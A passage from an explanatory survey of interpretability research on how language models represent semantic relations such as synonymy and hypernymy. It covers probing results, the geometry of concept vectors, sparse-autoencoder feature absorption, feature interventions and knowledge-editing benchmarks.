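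The scores may also be low because the probe has too many weights for the amount of data. LLaMA's hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, so each relation's table has nearly 17 million weights. The data contained only 1,637 pairs of senses for synonymy and 137 for antonymy, though each pair appeared in many combinations of sentences. With so few distinct pairs, a probe that large can fit its training data without finding a pattern that carries over to new words. FastText needs only 90,000 weights per relation, which may help explain why it scored slightly higher than LLaMA on antonymy. Cao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that antonymy depends on particular words and that fastText's vectors contain especially rich information about the word itself.

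### Direction and distance

The directionality scores were lower still. LLaMA scored highest, with 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.17 for hyponymy, but only 0.07 for each of the part-whole relations and 0.02 for synonymy. Cao and colleagues conclude that language models capture direction poorly.

To score on directionality, the probe has to be right in both orders. LLaMA's predictability scores for hypernymy and hyponymy, before subtraction, were 0.49 and 0.46. If we treat these as rough success rates and assume that success in one order is independent of success in the other, the probe would get both orders right about 23% of the time, close to the measured directionality of 25% before subtraction. So the probe's low accuracy explains most of the low directionality score.

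The probe's design also contributes, because it learns separate tables for hypernymy and hyponymy and nothing requires them to agree. If the researchers had made one table the mirror image of the other, done the same for the part-whole relations, and made the remaining tables symmetric, the probe would have reversed its answer correctly every time. The inconsistency between the two orders is therefore a property of the tables the probe learned, and doesn't show that LLaMA's hidden states fail to distinguish robins from birds.

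Transitivity scores fell as the chain grew longer. LLaMA stayed above 0.10 for pairs between two and six links apart but did worse than its random control at nine links. Averaged over all distances, it scored 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy. ModernBERT scored 0.11 and 0.06, and the other two models were below zero on both.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the drop with the words "gym", "building" and "object". People write about gyms and buildings in similar ways, because both contain things and have a location, but sentences about objects in general have little in common with sentences about gyms. A probe trained on direct links would therefore have little evidence for connecting "gym" to "object".

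The test measures accuracy on indirect pairs. It does not check, as Lin and Ng did, whether the probe accepted each link in the chain before rejecting the conclusion, so a low score does not show how often the probe contradicts itself.

### The word itself or its sentence

A hidden state mixes information about a word with information about its sentence. To find out which matters more, Cao and colleagues removed each in turn and retrained the probes. They hid the word by masking it or, in LLaMA, by using the hidden state just before it. They removed the context by changing attention, the mechanism that draws in information from other words, to give those words either no weight or all equal weight.

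For LLaMA, the word itself mattered more. Its hypernymy score fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the right context. ModernBERT and LLaDA showed the opposite pattern, with drops of 0.11 and 0.12 without the word but 0.15 and 0.17 without the context. (Part of the paper's discussion states this the other way round, but its tables and abstract agree.)

On indirect hypernyms, removing the context raised LLaMA's score by 0.07, while removing the word lowered it by 0.24. This fits the gym example, where the sentences offer little help. The comparison between models is less controlled, because ModernBERT is about a twentieth of LLaMA's size and the models had different training data.

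### Both words in one prompt

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, got far higher scores from the same LLaMA model by putting both words in the same prompt. They used 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, in short prompts such as "The word A relates to B". They then averaged the hidden states across the prompt at each layer and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word in the test set appeared in the training set. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

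| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Larger models scored higher on every relation. No layer specialized in a particular relation, and the information was spread widely across the middle layers of each model.

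Diera and Scherp rank synonymy as the hardest relation. Layer averages clearly support this for the two small models, but for Llama, hypernymy was harder on average. At Llama's best layer, the two relations differ by only 0.01, well within the margin of error.

Some of the probe's success may come from cues other than meaning. Many antonyms differ only by a prefix, like "happy" and "unhappy", and a probe could learn to spot the prefix even in words it hadn't seen in training. WordNet also gives adjectives no hypernyms, so a probe that recognizes a pair of adjectives can rule out two of the five classes. The probe also depended partly on the wording of the prompts. When Diera and Scherp replaced the prompts with "A occurs with B", its average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer still did well.

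They also compared the hidden states of word pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers, synonyms, antonyms and random pairs were all almost equally similar by this measure, even though the probe could tell them apart. Garcia's result for coaches and bicycles also relied on closeness, so it may understate what BERT had encoded about synonyms.

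### Reversing the pairs

To test direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each prompt and switched the expected label between hypernymy and hyponymy. This test used only kind-of pairs and unrelated pairs. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

| Original pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
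| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Accuracy fell much more for the hyponymy pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that models encode hierarchies in a biased way that favours hypernymy.

However, the probe seems to have learned something about the words in the hypernymy and hyponymy sets as well as the direction of the relation. Swapping the words in a hyponymy pair makes it a hypernymy pair, but on Llama the probe recognized only 65% of these swapped pairs, compared with 88% of the original hypernymy pairs. The relation and word order are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the words. The researchers drew the two sets separately from WordNet, and one may contain broader or more familiar categories than the other. Training on every pair in both orders would remove the difference between the sets.

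### Why one model scored 0.10 and 0.74

For synonymy in Llama 3.1 8B, Cao and colleagues report a score of 0.10, while Diera and Scherp report 0.74. Several differences in method contribute to this gap, some more than others.

Subtracting the random control explains little, because the first score was only 0.15 before subtraction. (It matters more for hypernymy, where it took away half of the score.)

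Class balance matters more. Synonyms made up a fifth of Diera and Scherp's pairs but about 7% of Cao and colleagues'. Suppose a probe finds 74% of synonyms and mislabels 5% of other pairs as synonyms. If a fifth of the pairs are synonyms, its F1 score is 0.76. If only 7% are, nearly half of the pairs it labels as synonyms are wrong, and the score drops to 0.62. Rare classes are also harder to learn, which would lower the score further.

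That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. The most likely reason for the rest is that Diera and Scherp's model processed both words together. When a language model reads "The word happy relates to joyful", it can compare the two words, and the probe only has to read the result. In the other study, the model processed each word separately, so the probe had to work out the relation from two unconnected hidden states. The first design shows what the model can compute when given a pair, and the second shows how much of the relation is already present in its representation of each word.

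Diera and Scherp also report results from the best of 32 layers and include verbs and adjectives, while Cao and colleagues' main results use the final layer and nouns. Running both probes on the same pairs would show how much each difference contributes.

In both studies, synonymy was hard to read from Llama's hidden states, although other relations were nearly as hard in the second. The results for antonymy differ. It was the easiest relation to read in Diera and Scherp's study, but in Cao and colleagues' test it scored only 0.15 in Llama, and it scored lower than synonymy in ModernBERT and LLaDA.

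### Hierarchies as right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predict what geometric shape a relation should have, whereas probes test whether the relation can be found. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, which compares the final hidden state with a fixed vector for each token. The model computes the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. A larger dot product makes the token more probable.

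If a researcher adds a vector ℓ to the hidden state, the balance between two tokens changes. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities shifts by

ℓ · (*g*₁ − *g*₂)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the tokens' vectors. A vector that stands for "animal" and nothing else should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It must therefore have the same dot product with "dog" as with "eagle". Park and colleagues prove from this requirement that

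ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Two vectors with a dot product of zero are at right angles, or orthogonal. The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, which distinguishes mammals from other animals. In two dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0), "mammal" (1, 1) and "bird" (1, −1). All three share the first number, and the second distinguishes mammals from birds.

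A set of alternative categories forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one category at each corner. Four categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, can form a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet. They first applied whitening, which stretches and rotates the space until the token vectors are equally spread out in every direction, without changing the model's predictions. They then estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words. The remaining words' dot products with that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. The cosine between each parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero, as predicted.

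They also calculated the effect of adding a vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". The theory predicts that this won't change the relative probability of any mammal and reptile. On average, the vector shifted the balance between plant and animal words by 5.13, and the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the relative probability of a particular mammal and reptile often changes by a factor of three or more.

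### Whether any grouping would do

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these patterns would appear almost anywhere. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, roughly the number Gemma-2B uses, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Whitening pushes the token vectors even further apart.

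Critics ran Park and colleagues' code on emotions and found that words for joy were orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They got similar results from nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and from token vectors that had never been trained. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes. This objection is hard to answer, because almost any small set of points in a space with so many dimensions will form the corners of a polytope.

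For hierarchies, the tendency of random vectors towards right angles does not by itself produce the predicted result. If two unrelated concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), subtracting the first from the second gives (−1, 1), whose cosine with the first is −0.71, not zero. The cosine is zero only if the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a component at right angles to it.

Overlapping word lists can produce this pattern even when the categories mean nothing. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens, each at right angles to all the others, and a made-up category called "bleggs" that contains three of them. The vector for bleggs is the average of its members, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). A type of blegg that contains only the first token has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the blegg vector from this gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with the blegg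 vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as in a perfect hierarchy. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made the related point that, in one of the original figures, mammals count as animals partly because the researchers had used mammals to calculate the animal direction.

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes relevant controls. When they replaced the true parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from zero, but this would happen in any case, as the example of two unrelated vectors shows. When they shuffled the token vectors so that each word had another word's vector, the right angles remained, which confirms that overlapping word lists are enough to produce them.

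In their best control, they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from those used for "animal". The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This suggests that the missing mammals share a direction with the other animals, which words in made-up categories would not. The result is evidence that the token vectors reflect the hierarchy, but the effect is much smaller than it appears in the original plots.

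A test on different material found almost no sign of the predicted geometry. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) estimated vectors in the same way for texts about mathematical structures, using the hidden states of two reasoning models. For true parents, the cosine was between −0.67 and −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random concepts. If the vectors are equally long, these values imply a cosine of only about 0.1 between a concept and its parent. The vectors represented whole texts rather than single words, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one for Gemma's vocabulary, but it counts against treating right angles as a general rule. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the original method works only for single-token concepts, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player.

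*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds a hierarchical arrangement of concepts in both language models and word2vec, a much simpler method that learns vectors from which words appear near each other. The directions along which the vectors vary most separate broad categories, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. On this account, the hierarchy is real, but it comes from patterns of word use and does not require exact right angles.

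## Switching features on and off inside the model

A probe can find a relation in a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses the relation, researchers change the hidden states during a run and observe what happens. Unlike an edit to the model's weights, the change lasts only for that run.

Researchers learn little from changing single numbers in a hidden state, because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. So they first express the hidden state in terms of features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts.

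### Rewriting a hidden state as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that does this rewriting. Its encoder works out how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the active features:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

*h* is the hidden state, *f* lists how active each feature is, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt hidden state. The network learns *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The network is trained to rebuild hidden states accurately while keeping most features inactive, which is why it is called "sparse".

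In the invented example below, each hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "animal", (0, 1) for "small" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "tool". A feature's activity is the dot product of its direction and the hidden state, or zero if the product is negative.

| Word | Hidden state | "Animal" | "Small" | "Tool" | Rebuilt hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
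| mouse | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| elephant | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| hammer | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |

Three features fit into two numbers because they are never all active at once. Real dictionaries are much larger, and they rebuild hidden states only approximately. The features also come without labels, so researchers usually look at the texts in which a feature is most active and name it after what those texts have in common.

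A researcher removes a feature by setting its activity to zero. Removing "small" from the mouse changes its hidden state to (2, 0), the same as the elephant's. The researcher injects a feature by raising its activity. Injecting "small" into the elephant with an activity of 1 changes its hidden state to (2, 1), the same as the mouse's original state.

Injecting a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect that would not otherwise occur, while removing it tests whether it is necessary for an effect that already occurs. The two tests can give different results if, for example, two features each lead a model to answer that a robin is an animal. Injecting either one may produce the answer, but removing one changes nothing as long as the other remains.

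### Adding and removing relations in Llama

Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders to follow up their finding that a probe could read four relations from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a new linear probe on the activities of 32,768 features and then worked through four steps:

1. For each relation, they ranked the features by the size of the probe's weights, ignoring whether a weight was positive or negative.
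2. They tried several cut-offs and kept the smallest number of features that had at least 90% of the effect of the top 327, which make up 1% of the dictionary. For Llama, this was 256.
3. They injected those features into unrelated word pairs. The flip rate is the net increase in the share of pairs that the probe assigns to the relation.
4. They removed the features from pairs that do have the relation. The drop rate is the share of pairs for which the probe's answer changes from right to wrong.

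In both tests, the probe's output was always one of the four relations, and "unrelated" was not an option. The researchers also measured the margin, the probe's score for the right relation minus its highest score for any other. The table gives the results for Llama at the layer with the largest effect, with changes in the margin on a standardized scale.

| Relation | Flip rate | Drop rate | Change in margin after injection | Change in margin after removal |
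|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 | +1.88 | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 | +2.97 | −0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 | +3.07 | −0.18 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 | +2.14 | −0.35 |

Injecting the hypernymy features often made the probe answer "hypernymy", but removing them changed its answer in only about a third of cases. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, while hyponymy depends on a small set. They connect this to their word-order test, in which swapping the two words hurt results for hyponymy more than for hypernymy.

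The drop rates only weakly support this contrast, since 0.35 and 0.41 are close. A drop rate also can't exceed the share of pairs that the probe originally got right. The paper doesn't correct for this, but a rough correction is to divide the drop rates by the earlier probe's accuracy on the two relations (0.75 and 0.84), which gives 0.47 and 0.49. The margins show a much clearer difference. However, synonymy also has a high flip rate and a low drop rate, so it could be redundantly encoded as well.

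The ranking may also make removal look weaker than injection. It ignores the sign of the weights, so the 256 features can include some that lower the relation's score. Removing those would raise the score and offset part of the drop caused by removing the others.

As a control, the researchers repeated each intervention with 256 random features, and the effects were less than 10% as large. This shows that changing just any 256 features doesn't produce the same effect. But removing the features with the largest weights in a linear probe should change the probe's score more than removing random ones, whether or not Llama uses them. If one feature has a weight of 3 and another has a weight of 0.1, removing the first changes the score 30 times as much when both are equally active.

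Interventions had much less effect on the two smaller models, with flip rates of at most 0.09 in GPT-2 and 0.25 in Pythia-70M. For Llama, the average flip rate fell from 0.72 to 0.48 when the researchers changed the prompt to "A occurs with B", but it stayed at 0.70 when the prompt contained only the two words. The average drop rate rose from 0.40 to more than 0.50 in both cases, perhaps because the probe's predictions were less confident for unfamiliar prompts.

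All these results describe the probe's answers, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about what Llama would write. Injecting hypernymy features into a prompt about a dog and a table may lead the probe to answer "hypernymy" while Llama still writes that a dog is not a kind of table.

### General features with gaps

In the invented example, the "animal" feature is active for every animal. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that real features often have unexpected gaps. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A different feature, active on forms of "short", carried the first-letter information instead.

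The researchers confirmed this by removing the "short" feature while the model was identifying the word's first letter. This affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once they had subtracted the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, removing what was left had no significant effect.

They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. It happens because training favours using fewer features. The next table illustrates this with "animal" and "dog". Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for a dog, where the second number stands for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Each feature has one direction for the encoder, which sets the feature's activity, and another for the decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state.

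| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal": encoder, decoder | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| "Dog": encoder, decoder | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Activity of "animal" and "dog" for a cat | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activity of "animal" and "dog" for a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Rebuilt hidden state for a dog | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both versions rebuild the hidden states perfectly, but the version with absorption needs only one active feature for a dog. If 20% of tokens concern other animals and 5% concern dogs, the average total activity is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Training therefore pushes the network towards absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of features where the specific one never occurs without the general one.

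The first feature tracks animals other than dogs. A researcher who looked at the texts in which it is most active would find cats, horses and cows, and would probably label it "animal". Because the feature is inactive on "dog", the researcher might then conclude that the model does not treat dogs as animals, although the hidden state (1, 1) contains the full "animal" direction. Removing the feature from a sentence about a dog would also have no effect, which might suggest that being an animal does not affect how the model handles dogs. Both errors would come from a gap in the dictionary. The same problem can affect part-of relations. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that leaves out India.

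Absorption might also explain some of the hypernymy result. If specific features carry part of the information about general categories, removing the top-ranked hypernymy features would leave that part in place. The redundancy would then come from how the sparse autoencoder divides up the hidden state, not from Llama.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that used fewer features at a time. Their measure counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive, so it probably understates the problem. In a simulation, the general feature sometimes stayed active, but its activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present. They measured rates only for first letters, which are easy to check, and the rates for categories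 such as animals may differ.

The pressure to use few features can also have the opposite result, with a general feature replacing the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this saves effort. Suppose a text mentions *k* kinds of animal, and the hidden state represents each kind as the "animal" direction plus α times a part of its own. Each active feature costs λ. Using a separate feature for each kind costs λ*k* and rebuilds the hidden state exactly. Using "animal" alone costs λ, plus an error of α²*k*. The general feature alone is cheaper when

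λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With two kinds of animal and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If the text mentions only one kind, the specific feature always gives a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, even though the general feature survives.

### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. Each dictionary must reconstruct the hidden state using only its own features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used five dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 features.

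In the dog example, the smallest dictionary may have room for "animal" but not for "dog". If "animal" is inactive on a dog, the rebuilt state is (0, 0), which has a squared error of 2. If it is active, the rebuilt state is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Training the small dictionary therefore makes "animal" more likely to be active on dogs, even though the full dictionary could rebuild the state without it.

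The table compares this design with an otherwise similar standard one, when both use an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in hidden states explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionary greatly reduced absorption, but it rebuilt the hidden states with accuracy two percentage points lower and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to have a separate "Lily" feature. The Matryoshka version kept a general feature without such gaps.

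Later work supports the Matryoshka design but does not consider the problem solved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that absorption tends to get worse in larger dictionaries, except with Matryoshka. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method does not fix every defect of sparse autoencoders.

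Another approach builds the hierarchy into the network. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each general feature its own small dictionary of specific ones. A "corgi" feature can be active only if the "dog" feature is. The design follows Park and colleagues' theory, in which the vector for a specific concept is the general concept's vector plus another vector.

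This network also had less absorption and fewer duplicate features for different languages than a standard one. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active features at the end of 1,000 English passages and their translations. Their published figures imply that English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight features in this network, compared with 3.1 in the standard one, and that French and Spanish shared 5.1, compared with 4.4.

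In the learned hierarchies, a specific feature does not always represent a kind of the general one. The general feature for marriage has specific features for engagement and divorce, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. The general feature for the San Francisco Bay Area has a specific feature for Stanford, which is part of the area. The rule about which features can be active together does not distinguish these relations from the one between dogs and corgis.

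Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that even unrelated features can satisfy this rule. (A different Cao developed the probe for six relations.) One feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so the usual method classified party politics as a kind of time. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, which made it a "parent" of many others.

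They therefore add a second requirement, that the directions of both features resemble the direction a probe finds for the specific concept. Their network, which encourages this during training, found more pairs that met both requirements than earlier designs, and it had about as little absorption as Matryoshka. The design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which is also meant for hierarchies, had more absorption than a standard network. These comparisons used only GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and the first requirement favours a network designed to enforce it.

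### Changing what the model writes

Even with a better dictionary, researchers have to look at a model's output to learn whether it uses the features. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160m, a small model from 2023, using families of related words from WordNet, such as a category and its members. Injecting a family's shared direction raised the model's score for the category's name, and reversing the direction lowered it. Random directions had weaker effects.

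Unlike the interventions on Llama, these changed the model's output. But injecting the direction for a single member, such as "dog", raised the score for the category's name, "animal", by the same median amount as injecting the category's own direction. The effect may come from a general association between the words, so the result doesn't isolate a feature for the category itself.

Anthropic's interventions on a larger model were more specific. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This tool is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates part of the model's computation instead of just reconstructing a hidden state.

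The researchers found one group of features for the idea of an opposite, another for smallness, and a third for the language of the prompt. The first two groups contained largely the same features across languages. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the researchers' simplified diagrams for all three.

They then replaced each group with features from a different prompt:

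- **Opposite to synonym:** They replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Small to hot:** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **One language to another:** They replaced the features that identify the language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

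Features from an English prompt changed the meaning of the model's French and Chinese answers without changing their language. This is better evidence of shared concepts than matching answers in English and French would be. However, the features that promote words for "large" had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the model's default output.

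The swap from opposites to synonyms needed an unnaturally strong intervention. The researchers made the synonym features six times as active as they had been in their original prompt, and the output began to change at about four times the original activity. At such strengths, features can have effects that they would not have in normal use. The swap also removed the "opposite" features while adding the synonym features, so it does not show by itself whether the "opposite" features were necessary.

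A broader test also supports shared features between languages, but the amount of overlap is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, and found the most overlap in the model's middle layers. In a later note, *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee report that the measured overlap grows with the length of the text. Features have more chances to become active for reasons unrelated to meaning in longer texts, so some of the overlap may be spurious. This problem does not affect the three swaps, which tested specific features.

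Shared features do not depend on English either. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features across languages in every mixture, including one without English, and language-specific features became important in the later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues' swaps changed the words the model wrote, which fills the main gap in Diera and Scherp's results. But the published swaps cover only opposites and synonyms of a couple of adjectives, while Diera and Scherp tested four relations on a large set of word pairs. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples that had worked, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swaps therefore show that shared features for opposites exist,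 but not how often the model relies on them.

The two studies also test different uses of antonymy. Haiku's "opposite" features become active just before the model has to produce an opposite, whereas Llama's antonymy features help a probe recognize that two given words are opposites. A model may be able to do one without the other, as the gap between generators and validators shows. The studies' geometric findings agree, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "synonym" and "opposite" do not point in opposite directions, even though they produce opposite answers, and Diera and Scherp measured similar cosines for synonyms and antonyms.

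Neither study shows that a model uses a feature for a category to work out the properties of its members. A direct test would be to inject the "bird" features into a prompt about an invented animal and ask whether the animal has feathers, whether it is a vertebrate and whether it is a fish. If the features represent the category as the model uses it, all three answers should change together, and injecting features for a loosely related idea such as "nest" should not have the same effect.

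## Teaching a model something new about a category

Researchers can also teach a model a new fact about one animal and test whether its answers to related questions change to match. If a model learns that a Siamese is a kind of dog, it should also answer that a Siamese barks. The model can't get that answer from memory, because text about Siamese cats would lead it to answer "meow".

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) lists the properties of 41 everyday categories. The table uses its lists for cats and dogs to show what this change should do.

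| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound a Siamese makes | Meow | Bark |
| Young of a Siamese | Kitten | Puppy |
| What a Siamese likes to do | Chase | Fetch |
| Siamese has fur and four legs, is born in a litter | Yes | Yes |
| Sound a Persian (another cat breed) makes | Meow | Meow |
| Sound a Labrador makes | Bark | Bark |

The new fact leaves some questions open, such as whether a Siamese still has blue eyes, which is a property of the breed and not of cats in general.

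### How researchers make an edit

One way to edit a fact is to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does this by continuing the model's training on the new sentence. ROME, short for "rank-one model editing", makes a more targeted change to one table of weights, *W*. When the model reads "Siamese", this table receives a list of numbers *k* and outputs *Wk*. In simplified form, ROME replaces *W* with

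*W* + *uk*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*)

This edit adds *u* to the output for *k* and changes nothing for inputs at right angles to *k*. The researcher chooses *u* so that the model completes "A Siamese is a kind of" with "dog". The model's outputs for Labradors and Persians should change little if their inputs are nearly at right angles to *k*.

The other way to teach a model something new about a category is to leave its weights unchanged and start the prompt with "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog". Researchers used much the same method to correct a model's answers to clusters of yes/no questions it had failed, by stating the missing facts.

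### Property changes in TAXI

Powell and colleagues made 976 edits to Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. They moved 164 kinds of animal, plant, food, drink, vehicle and musical instrument into other categories within the same broad group, so a guitar could become a trumpet but not a dog. The model then answered multiple-choice questions that included the old category or property as a wrong option.

| | New category right | Changed properties right | Unchanged properties right |
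|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Fact in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | not tested | 86% | 91% |

Fine-tuning nearly always taught the model the new category, but its accuracy on the properties that should have changed rose only from 14% to 23%, no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Even that rise may mean only that the model assigned less probability to the old property.

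ROME did better than its score suggests, because it failed to change the category at all in 22% of cases. If the model answered those cases as the unedited model would, it got about 51% of the changed properties right when the edit worked, slightly more than with the fact in the prompt.

The 19 human participants had an advantage over the model because their instructions explained that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, and gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. The model saw only the sentence beginning "Imagine". Giving it the same explanation would make the comparison fairer.

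The published property lists also have gaps. They include "is a mammal" for dogs but not for cats. Taken literally, they imply that a Siamese should become a mammal when it is reclassified as a dog.

### Ripple effects among other facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, changes facts from Wikidata, such as who someone's siblings are. Three of its six tests are close to the question about categories:

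- **Logical generalization:** Does the model respect the rules of the relation, such as the symmetry of "sibling" or the transitivity of "located in"?
- **Compositionality:** Does the model combine the new fact with others it knows, as it would have to combine "a Siamese is a dog" with "dogs bark"?
- **Relation specificity:** Do unaffected facts about the same subject stay the same?

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. Popular subjects are those with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

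| Test | Subjects | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Random | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Logical generalization | Popular | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Relation specificity | Random | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Relation specificity | Popular | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Stating the fact in the prompt worked better throughout, including on compositionality. On facts recently added to Wikidata, the model correctly combined the new fact with another fact about its object in 74.8% of cases, compared with 47.8% after ROME.

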